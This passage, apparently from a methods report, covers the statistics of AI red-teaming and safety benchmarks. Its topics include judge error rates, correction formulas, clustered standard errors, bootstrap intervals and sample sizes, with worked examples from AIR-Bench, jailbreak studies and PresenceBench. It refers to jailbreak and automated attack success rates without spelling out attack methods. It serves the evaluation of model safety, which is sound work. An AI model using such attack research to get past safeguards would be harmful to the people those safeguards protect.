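Dividing all successes by all attempts gives the right answer here only because everyone in a group is equally skilled. If half the people had a 50% chance per attempt and the other half had 10%, the less skilled half would make five times as many attempts on average before stopping. The combined rate would be 17%, although the average chance of success is 30%.

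A safeguard can also reduce harmful answers by making people give up sooner. Suppose a safeguard leaves the chance of success at 20% per attempt but is so tedious that people make 10 attempts instead of 20. Successes per person fall from 4 to 2, but an analyst who adjusts for attempts would find no benefit because the rate per attempt doesn't change. Whether to adjust depends on whether the question is how well the model resists each attempt or how many harmful answers a person gets in practice.

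The cleanest solution is to ask everyone for the same number of attempts, whether or not they succeed. If organisers can't do that, they can give everyone the same amount of time and report attempts and successes separately. Organisers also need to assign participants to models. Kim and colleagues let participants choose which chatbot to attack. That suited a study of the red-teamers' experience, but it would make a comparison of the chatbots unreliable.

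### How judge errors change each effect size

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that the diagnosis by Chouldechova and colleagues is qualitative, since it doesn't measure how much evidence is lost or show where more data would help. For judge errors, though, their paper includes a formula that makes part of the loss easy to calculate:

E = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

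Here *a* is the true failure rate and E is the rate the judge reports on average. TPR, the true positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of real failures the judge marks as failures. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of safe responses it wrongly marks as failures.

Suppose the AIR-Bench rates of 7.54% for Qwen and 0.63% for Gemma were exactly right, and a new judge had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% for both models. The reported rates would be

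Qwen: 0.8 × 7.54% + 0.01 × 92.46% = 6.96%

Gemma: 0.8 × 0.63% + 0.01 × 99.37% = 1.50%

The rate ratio falls from 12.0 to 4.6 because false positives make up 13% of Qwen's reported failures but 66% of Gemma's. Missed failures alone don't change the ratio, because they reduce both rates by the same factor. The ratio stays at 12.0 with no false positives and falls to 1.9 with a false positive rate of 5%.

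The next table shows how the same judge's errors would change other effect sizes with 150 responses per prompt, if the errors were independent across responses. The values with judge errors, and both values of d, come from the fitted Beta distributions.

| Measure | Perfect judge | Judge with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rate ratio | 12.0 | 4.6 |
| Rate difference | 6.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Cohen's d | 0.46 | 0.46 |
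| Vargha-Delaney A | about 0.61 | about 0.60 |
| Pairs that tie | about 69% | about 18% |
| Win ratio | 5.1 to 7.4 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Qwen prompts with at least one failure | 27% | about 84% |
| Gemma prompts with at least one failure | 5.1% | about 79% |

False failures distort the at-least-one-in-150 rate most. If each non-failing response has a 1% chance of being counted as a failure, a prompt that never truly fails has a 78% chance of at least one false failure in 150 responses (1 − 0.99^150 = 0.78), so almost all of the difference between the models in this rate disappears.

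These false failures also remove most of the ties at zero, but A hardly changes. When neither prompt truly fails, the false failures make it random which has the higher count, so each prompt wins half of the untied pairs, which averages to the same half point per pair that ties gave. The win ratio ignores ties, so turning them into random wins and losses pulls it towards 1.

Cohen's d stays the same for a different reason. The judge's errors change each prompt's failure probability from p to 0.01 + 0.79p. This shrinks both the difference between the means and the spread between prompts by nearly the same factor, which cancels in d. Stable values of d and A are therefore not evidence that the judge is accurate.

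The number of prompts that show a false failure depends heavily on whether the judge's errors are independent. If the judge instead misread the same 1% of prompts every time and never misread the others, only about 1% of the prompts that never truly fail would show a false failure. The overall rates would still be 6.96% and 1.50%.

The AIR-Bench data suggest that the real judge made few scattered errors on Gemma's responses. If every safe response had the same independent chance of a false positive, that chance could be at most about 0.035%, because a higher chance would have produced at least one failure in 150 responses on more than 5% of prompts (author's calculation). The false-positive rate could be higher only if the errors were concentrated on certain prompts.

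### Errors that differ between conditions

A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, calls a comparison valid if both rates have the same kind of estimand and the judge has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both conditions. If the judge is better than chance, equal error rates guarantee that the model with the higher true rate will also have the higher reported rate on average. But they don't preserve the ratio between the rates, as the fall from 12.0 to 4.6 shows.

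When the judge's error rates differ between models, even the direction of the comparison can be wrong. If the judge's false positive rate were 1% for Qwen and 6.5% for Gemma, with 80% sensitivity for both, the reported rates would be equal, even though the judge would classify 98% of Qwen's responses and 93% of Gemma's correctly.

It isn't enough for the judge to be equally accurate on both systems either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the reported failure rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second (author's calculation).

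A judge's error rate can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. The judges ranked the two models in opposite orders, so at least one ranking must be wrong.

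*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger check, in which people labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful. The responses came from four models under five kinds of attack. People considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful, but it notes that labels became rarer as harmfulness increased, which fits the counts. The sample was deliberately spread across models and attacks, so 22% isn't an estimate for any one evaluation.

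Attacks that sample many responses get more chances to fool the judge as well as the model. One attack in that study used up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. Matching the number of attempts doesn't solve this, because both conditions then accumulate false successes. In that study, results became more reliable when evaluators collected several flagged responses per prompt. In the AIR-Bench example, requiring five flagged responses out of 150 would cut the share of never-failing prompts wrongly counted as failing from 78% to about 2%, but it would also miss many prompts that really fail 1% of the time.

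### Correcting for the judge

If the error rates are known, solving the formula for *a* gives the true rate:

a = (E − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives in this form for failure rates. It turns 6.96% and 1.50% back into 7.54% and 0.63%. Evaluators have to estimate the error rates from human-labelled responses, and when failures are rare, a small error in the estimated false positive rate can change the corrected rates a lot. If the true false positive rate is 1%, an estimate of 0.8% gives a corrected ratio of about 9, and an estimate of 1.2% gives about 19. An estimate of 1.5% makes the corrected rate for Gemma negative.

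Estimating a 1% false positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 hand-labelled safe responses (author's calculation). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the same correction to similarities between reviews of scientific papers. It used 94 negative examples, and the judge got three of them wrong. A sample of 94 is too small to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 5%.

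The labelled responses also have to resemble the unlabelled ones. In the check by Broadwater and Broadwater, the judge flagged 17 of the 104 responses that the human considered safe, a false positive rate of 16%. That can't be the rate for the full AIR-Bench runs, where the judge flagged only 7.54% of Qwen's responses and 0.63% of Gemma's. Using 16% in the formula would give both models negative failure rates (author's calculation). Nearly half of the labelled sample was failures, so it must have contained a much larger share of difficult cases than the runs did.

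*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that estimating a judge's error rates once and using them for both models can reverse the result. The correction formula divides by TPR − FPR, so a mismatch between the models has a larger effect when that difference is small. In a test where judges marked answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. In the harder of the two subjects tested, a shared correction gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately for each model before using the same error rates for both. The evidence comes from exam questions, but safety judges have the same weakness if their errors depend on a model's style.

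Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates. It takes the judge's rate over all responses and adds the average of the human label minus the judge label in a random sample. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends it for combining many automated labels with a few human ones. In the example, however, 1,000 human labels for Gemma would give a margin of error of about 0.65 percentage points, slightly more than the true rate (author's calculation).

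When failures are rare, evaluators can reduce human labeling by having people check only the responses that the judge flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real failures. In the AIR-Bench example, precision is 87% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma, which gives corrected rates of 6.03% and 0.50%. Both rates are too low because they leave out the failures the judge missed, but their ratio is again 12.0. This method works only if the evaluator estimates precision separately for each model and the judge misses the same share of failures in both.

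These methods correct average rates. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to every prompt's failure rate, with the same error rates for both models, would not change A or d, because the formula preserves the order of the prompts and the relative distances between them. It can't identify which of the prompts with one flagged response truly failed, so it doesn't restore the ties or the at-least-one-in-k rate. To correct those, people have to check the flagged responses and count again, starting with prompts that have only one or two.

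## How certain is the estimated difference?

Even with a perfect judge, a different set of prompts would give a different rate ratio. The standard error measures how different: it is the standard deviation an estimate would have if evaluators repeated the study many times. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of the ranges contain the true value. If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, the interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. (Numbers for P, Q, AIR-Bench and invented examples in this section are the author's calculations.)

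The standard error depends on what a repeated study would change. On AIR-Bench, Qwen gave 150 responses to each of 5,694 prompts, or 854,100 in all, and 7.54% of them were failures. A new study would use new prompts, and responses to the same prompt tend to have the same outcome. Under the fitted Beta distribution, which accounts for this, the standard error of the failure rate is about 0.27 percentage points. Treating all the responses as independent would give √(0.0754 × 0.9246 / 854,100), or about 0.03 points, which is less than one-ninth as large.

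| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval if responses are independent | 95% interval if only prompts are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's failure rate over Gemma's | 12.0 | 11.6 to 12.3 | 9.7 to 14.8 |
| P's failure rate minus Q's | 6 points | 3.8 to 8.2 | −11 to 23 |

For P and Q, the first method makes P look clearly worse, while the second leaves it unclear which model is worse. The second is right if the ten prompts are a sample from a larger population, because only one of the ten prompts provides evidence of how often prompts as bad as P's worst occur.

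An evaluator who cares only about the 5,694 prompts on the list can ignore the uncertainty from sampling other prompts, which leaves Qwen's rate with a standard error of about 0.02 points. This explains why the two AIR-Bench runs agreed so closely, at 7.50% and 7.54%. Both used the same prompts, so their agreement doesn't show how much the rate would change with different ones.

### Standard errors for grouped responses

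Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger population, and warns that pooling repeated answers as if they were independent gives the wrong standard error. The remedy is the clustered standard error, also called cluster-robust:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (y − ȳ)(y′ − ȳ)

Here SE₀ is the standard error for independent responses, n is the total number of responses and ȳ is the overall failure rate. The sum covers every ordered pair of different responses, y and y′, to the same prompt. If responses to a prompt tend to fail together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the responses are unrelated, the products sum to roughly zero.

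When every prompt has the same number of responses, a simpler calculation gives almost the same result. The analyst divides the standard deviation of the prompts' failure rates by the square root of the number of prompts. For P, that is 27.5/√10, or about 8.7 failures per 100 responses.

Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage, and nearly doubled it on mathematics problems translated into several languages. The threefold increase came from different questions about the same passage, although *evalci*, whose software calculates clustered and paired standard errors, cites it as an effect of sampling the same item repeatedly. Repeated responses to safety prompts can have a much larger effect, such as the ninefold increase for Qwen.

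When people do the red-teaming, each person's attacks form a cluster. Ganguli and colleagues studied 324 crowdworkers, but a small group made most of the attacks. If people differ greatly in skill, the pooled success rate is therefore at best about as precise as one from 77 equally active people.

Prompts can form clusters too. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts for each of its 314 intents. If the failure rates of prompts with the same intent had a correlation of 0.2, Qwen's standard error would rise from 0.27 to about 0.57 points. Broadwater and Broadwater kept prompts with the same intent together when training their risk-ranking program, but resampled prompts individually for its confidence intervals, so those intervals may be too narrow.

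### How many prompts are enough?

Miller relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values with finite variance is approximately normal. The theorem doesn't specify how many values are enough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that a few hundred questions can be too few for this approximation.

One simulation study drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal-theory interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

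Rare failures make this much worse. Suppose 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. About 37% of samples of 100 prompts contain no failing prompt, and for those samples the normal-theory interval runs from 0 to 0. Across all samples, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups, where clustered standard errors again gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. The method that worked was a hierarchical model, which estimates the overall rate and the variation between groups together:

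p_t ~ Beta(cθ, c(1 − θ))

Here p_t is the success rate in group t, θ is the overall rate, and a small c means that groups differ greatly. This is the beta-binomial model again, with α = cθ and β = c(1 − θ). The analyst also chooses prior distributions, which describe the plausible values of θ and c before the analyst sees the data. The result is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing θ if the model and the priors are right.

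This method had an advantage in the simulation because the data came from the same model that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried data that didn't match their priors, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal-theory ones. The two approaches should nearly agree when there are thousands of prompts, but with only ten, much of the information about prompts worse than any in the sample comes from the assumed Beta shape. An evaluator should therefore try another shape and see whether the interval changes.

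### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula for the standard error. For P's mean failure count, it works like this:

1. Draw ten prompts at random from P's ten, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some prompts appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean count of the ten prompts drawn.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

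The analyst must draw whole prompts, each with all its responses. Drawing individual responses would bring back the assumption that they are all independent.

P's data show where the method breaks down. The prompt with 88 failures is missing from 0.9^10, or 35%, of the resamples.

| Copies of the worst prompt | Share of resamples | Typical mean count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 39% | 10.0 |
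| 2 | 19% | 18.7 |
| 3 | 6% | 27.3 |
| 4 or more | 1% | 36 or more |

The resampled means fall into separate clusters with almost none in between. The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 28, but a mean of 5 almost never occurs. The interval for the ratio of P's failure rate to Q's is roughly 0.15 to 7.5. P's rate is about a third of Q's in the resamples that leave out the worst prompt, and usually at least twice Q's in those that include it.

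An interval this wide at least shows that the estimate is uncertain. A sample that misses the bad prompt is more misleading. If one prompt in ten were like P's worst, 35% of samples of ten would contain none. Resampling can't produce a count that the original sample didn't contain, so with only P's other counts, none of which exceeds 5, no resample could have a mean above 5. The interval would be narrow and would exclude the true mean of about 10.

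Bowyer and colleagues found that both bootstrap and normal-theory intervals were too narrow in small samples. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean but useful for more complicated estimates. When there are thousands of prompts and many of them fail, the bootstrap is a convenient way to get intervals for a rate ratio or the mean of the worst 10%.

### Why unlimited counts have no safe upper limit

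Better software can't fully solve the problem of unseen extremes. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no method can give a useful confidence interval for a mean if it must work for every distribution with a finite mean. For counts, which can't be negative, their argument implies that if a method's interval is guaranteed to contain the true mean 95% of the time for every such distribution, its upper limit must be infinite at least 95% of the time.

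A very rare kind of person can change the mean without appearing in the sample. Suppose one red-teamer in 100,000 runs an automated attack and achieves 10 million successes. Such people add 100 to the average number of successes per person, but a study of 200 people has a 99.8% chance of including none of them. The data will therefore almost always look the same whether or not such people exist, and a guaranteed interval has to allow for both possibilities. The same argument works with 10 billion successes or any larger number, so no finite upper limit is high enough.

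A cap on the count removes this problem. If every prompt gets 150 responses, an unseen 0.1% of prompts can add at most 0.15 failures to the mean count. With a cap, Hoeffding's 1963 inequality also guarantees that, for M independent prompts, the observed failure rate plus or minus √(ln 40 / (2M)) contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution.

With 5,694 prompts, the guaranteed margin is 1.8 percentage points either way, compared with about 0.5 for Qwen's normal-theory interval. With ten prompts it is 43 points, so the cap makes a guarantee possible, but not necessarily a precise one. Organisers of a red-teaming exercise can create such a cap by limiting attempts, or by estimating each person's success rate instead of their total successes.

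### Intervals and tests for A

Vargha-Delaney A has a built-in cap. It averages shares between 0 and 1, so one extreme count can't dominate its standard error. Brunner and colleagues give a large-sample variance that also allows for ties. For Q against P, it is

Var(A) ≈ v_P/n_P + v_Q/n_Q

For each of P's counts, the analyst finds the share of Q's counts that are higher, counting ties as half. The variance of those shares is v_P. Similarly, v_Q is the variance of the shares of P's counts that are below each of Q's. The variances are 0.128 and 0.008, and each model has ten prompts, so the standard error of A is about 0.117. Neither A nor its standard error would change if P's worst prompt had failed 8 times instead of 88.

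The bootstrap also works better for A. The average A is 0.88 in resamples that leave out P's worst prompt, 0.79 in those that include it once and 0.70 in those that include it twice. Within each of these groups, A typically varies by about 0.08, so the groups overlap and their humps merge into one.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 0.56 to 1.02, which includes impossible values above 1. Ruscio and Gera recommend the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap. This method starts with ordinary resampling but adjusts which percentiles form the ends of the interval. The adjustments account for resampled values tending to lie above or below the original estimate, and for a standard error that changes with the true value.

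They based their recommendation on a comparison of nine formula-based methods and three bootstrap methods. BCa intervals can be asymmetric, which suits a measure that can only range from 0 to 1. In a study of promises kept and broken in relationships, A was 0.83 and the interval ran from 0.729 to 0.892, which extends further below the estimate than above it.

An analyst can check whether A differs from 0.5 with the Brunner-Munzel test, which divides A − 0.5 by the standard error above. In small samples, the test compares this ratio with a t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. For P and Q, the ratio is 2.49 and the p-value is about 0.03. But an interval calculated from the logarithm of the win odds, which keeps the upper limit below 1, runs from 0.49 to 0.94 and so includes 0.5. With ten prompts, whether the difference is statistically significant depends on which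 approximation the analyst uses.

The ordinary Mann-Whitney test doesn't provide an interval for A, even though A comes directly from its U statistic. The test's standard error assumes that both conditions have the same distribution, which implies that A is 0.5. An interval also has to consider other values of A, for which that assumption is false.

The assumption can also be false when A is exactly 0.5, as in the earlier example where one condition's prompts all fail 5 times and the other's are split evenly between 0 and 10 failures. With equal, large numbers of prompts, the Mann-Whitney standard error is three quarters of the correct one, so a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 14% of the time. The Brunner-Munzel test avoids this because it estimates a separate variance for each condition.

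### When both models answer the same prompts

If two models are tested on the same prompts, a bootstrap should draw whole prompts, keeping both models' counts for each one. Drawing separately for each model would lose the pairing between the counts. The same rule applies to A, whose variance formula above assumes two independent groups, and to the same-prompt version of A. If the same red-teamers attack both models, the analyst draws red-teamers, keeping all of each person's attempts together.

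For a difference in failure rates, Miller gives a formula:

SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂

where r is the correlation between the two models' rates across prompts. When the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller's worked example has exactly these values but reports a reduction of only a third. The mistake carries over to the paper's estimate that an evaluation needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. The formula gives 727.

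Pairing helps much less when one model's failures vary far more than the other's. If the counts for P and Q in this report's first table came from the same prompts in the order listed, their correlation would be 0.52, but pairing would reduce the standard error only from 8.7 to 8.4 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from P's worst prompt, and Q's count on that prompt is too small to cancel much of it. For Qwen and Gemma, pairing with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error by about 12%.

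### When failures are rare

With no observed failures, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of zero width. The bootstrap does the same, since every resample contains only zeros. But the true failure rate could still be above zero.

If none of M independent cases fails, the Clopper-Pearson method gives an exact upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/M) on the failure rate. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be 2.5%.

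*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer better when given a description of the user's current state, such as how focused the person is. People checked 360 cases for responses below a minimum safety standard. GPT-5.6 Terra had no failures in 90 cases, which gives an upper limit of 4.02% for its failure rate using an exact interval. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The choice hardly matters here, since the Wilson and Bayesian upper limits are 4.1% and 4.0%.

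Repeating the same prompts doesn't lower this limit unless the analyst assumes something about how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose 90 prompts get 100 responses each and none of the 9,000 responses fails. If the responses were independent, the upper limit would be 0.04%. But if 4% of all prompts always fail, a sample of 90 prompts has about a 2.5% chance of missing them all. The guaranteed limit for the average failure rate in the whole population of prompts is therefore still 4.02%.

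*PresenceBench* also compares conditions with few failures. The model had 6 failures in 72 cases when it received both the user's state and instructions for adapting to it, and 1 in 72 when it received neither. The rate ratio is 6, with an approximate interval from 0.7 to 49. The difference of 6.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from −0.6 to 15.7, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.116.

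Arroyo Gallego and colleagues, whose company developed the description of the user's state, call the imbalance "hypothesis-generating". That is fair, but the result is not evidence of safety, because the interval includes a substantial increase in failures. About 150 independent cases per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

These 72 cases aren't fully independent either. The study had only 30 scenarios, so some cases in each condition must share a scenario. The study's intervals for user preferences account for this by resampling whole scenarios, but the Fisher test and the interval for the safety difference treat every case as independent.

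The number of failing prompts is a better guide to precision than the number of failures. In the StrongREJECT experiment, the 46 failures with safety instructions came from six prompts. The standard error of the failure rate is therefore at least 40% of the rate itself. It would have been about 15% if the 46 failures had been independent.

### More prompts or more responses?

For a single model's failure rate, the variance of the estimate is

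(B + W/N) / M

where M is the number of prompts, N is the number of responses per prompt, B is the variance of the true failure probabilities between prompts, and W is the average variance of a single response within a prompt. More responses reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. For Qwen, B is about 0.042 and W about 0.028, so even unlimited responses would remove only 40% of the variance that remains with one response per prompt.

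The table shows three ways to spend almost the same number of responses.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Standard error of Qwen's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 28,470 | 1 | 0.16 points |
| 5,694 | 5 | 0.29 points |
| 190 | 150 | 1.49 points |

If new prompts cost nothing, one response per prompt gives the most precise estimate. Otherwise, the best number of responses per prompt, N, is √[(W/B) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a response)]. If writing a prompt costs as much as 100 responses, the best N for Qwen is about eight.

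In a paired comparison, where two similar models run on the same prompts, differences between prompts largely cancel, but the random variation within prompts remains. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10% cut in Qwen's failure rate, from 7.54% to 6.79%. The next table applies Miller's sample-size formula to this case. It assumes that both versions have Qwen's variances and, for the paired design, that their failure probabilities have a correlation of 0.9.

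| Responses per prompt from each version | Prompts needed per version, different prompts | Prompts needed, same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,300 | 8,800 |
| 5 | 13,100 | 2,700 |
| 150 | 11,600 | 1,200 |

Sampling 150 responses per prompt instead of 5 reduces the number of prompts needed by more than half if both models get the same prompts, but by only about a tenth if they get different ones. Sampling one response per prompt still requires the fewest responses in total, so sampling more responses per prompt is worthwhile mainly when good prompts are scarce.

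Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce random variation, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can turn variation within prompts into variation between them. In one of Miller's examples, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance that resampling cannot remove.

Questions about individual prompts require more responses to each prompt. An evaluator needs 299 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure on a prompt where the model fails 1% of the time. In Żatuchin's simulations for a study of brand recommendations, tests with five answers per condition to a single prompt detected a large Cliff's delta less than a fifth of the time. Reaching 80% power required 15 to 25 answers.

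Żatuchin suggests running a pilot study to estimate W, the variance within prompts, and B, the variance between them, then collecting N = 4W/B responses per prompt. With that many responses, 80% of the variance in the prompts' observed rates reflects real differences between them. For the distributions fitted to AIR-Bench, this rule gives three responses per prompt for Qwen and seven for Gemma. That is enough to tell high-risk prompts from low-risk ones, but far too few to find rare failures.

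To find those, an evaluator can sample extra responses only for the prompts that a risk ranking like Broadwater and Broadwater's puts at the top. The overall rate should still be estimated from only the first five responses to every prompt, which give an unbiased estimate. If every prompt with no failures in those five got 150 more responses, and the evaluator averaged each prompt's rate over all its responses, the expected estimate of Qwen's rate would rise from 7.5% to about 8.3%, because the prompts that failed early by bad luck would get no extra responses to bring their rates down.

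Stopping early causes a similar problem. If the organisers of a competition test for a difference every day and stop as soon as it is significant, their false alarm rate will be far higher than the usual 5%. Fellows developed tests for mean differences and for A that allow for repeated checks, provided each batch of data is large enough for the normal approximation. Without such a test, the organisers need to fix the number of participants and attempts before they see any results.
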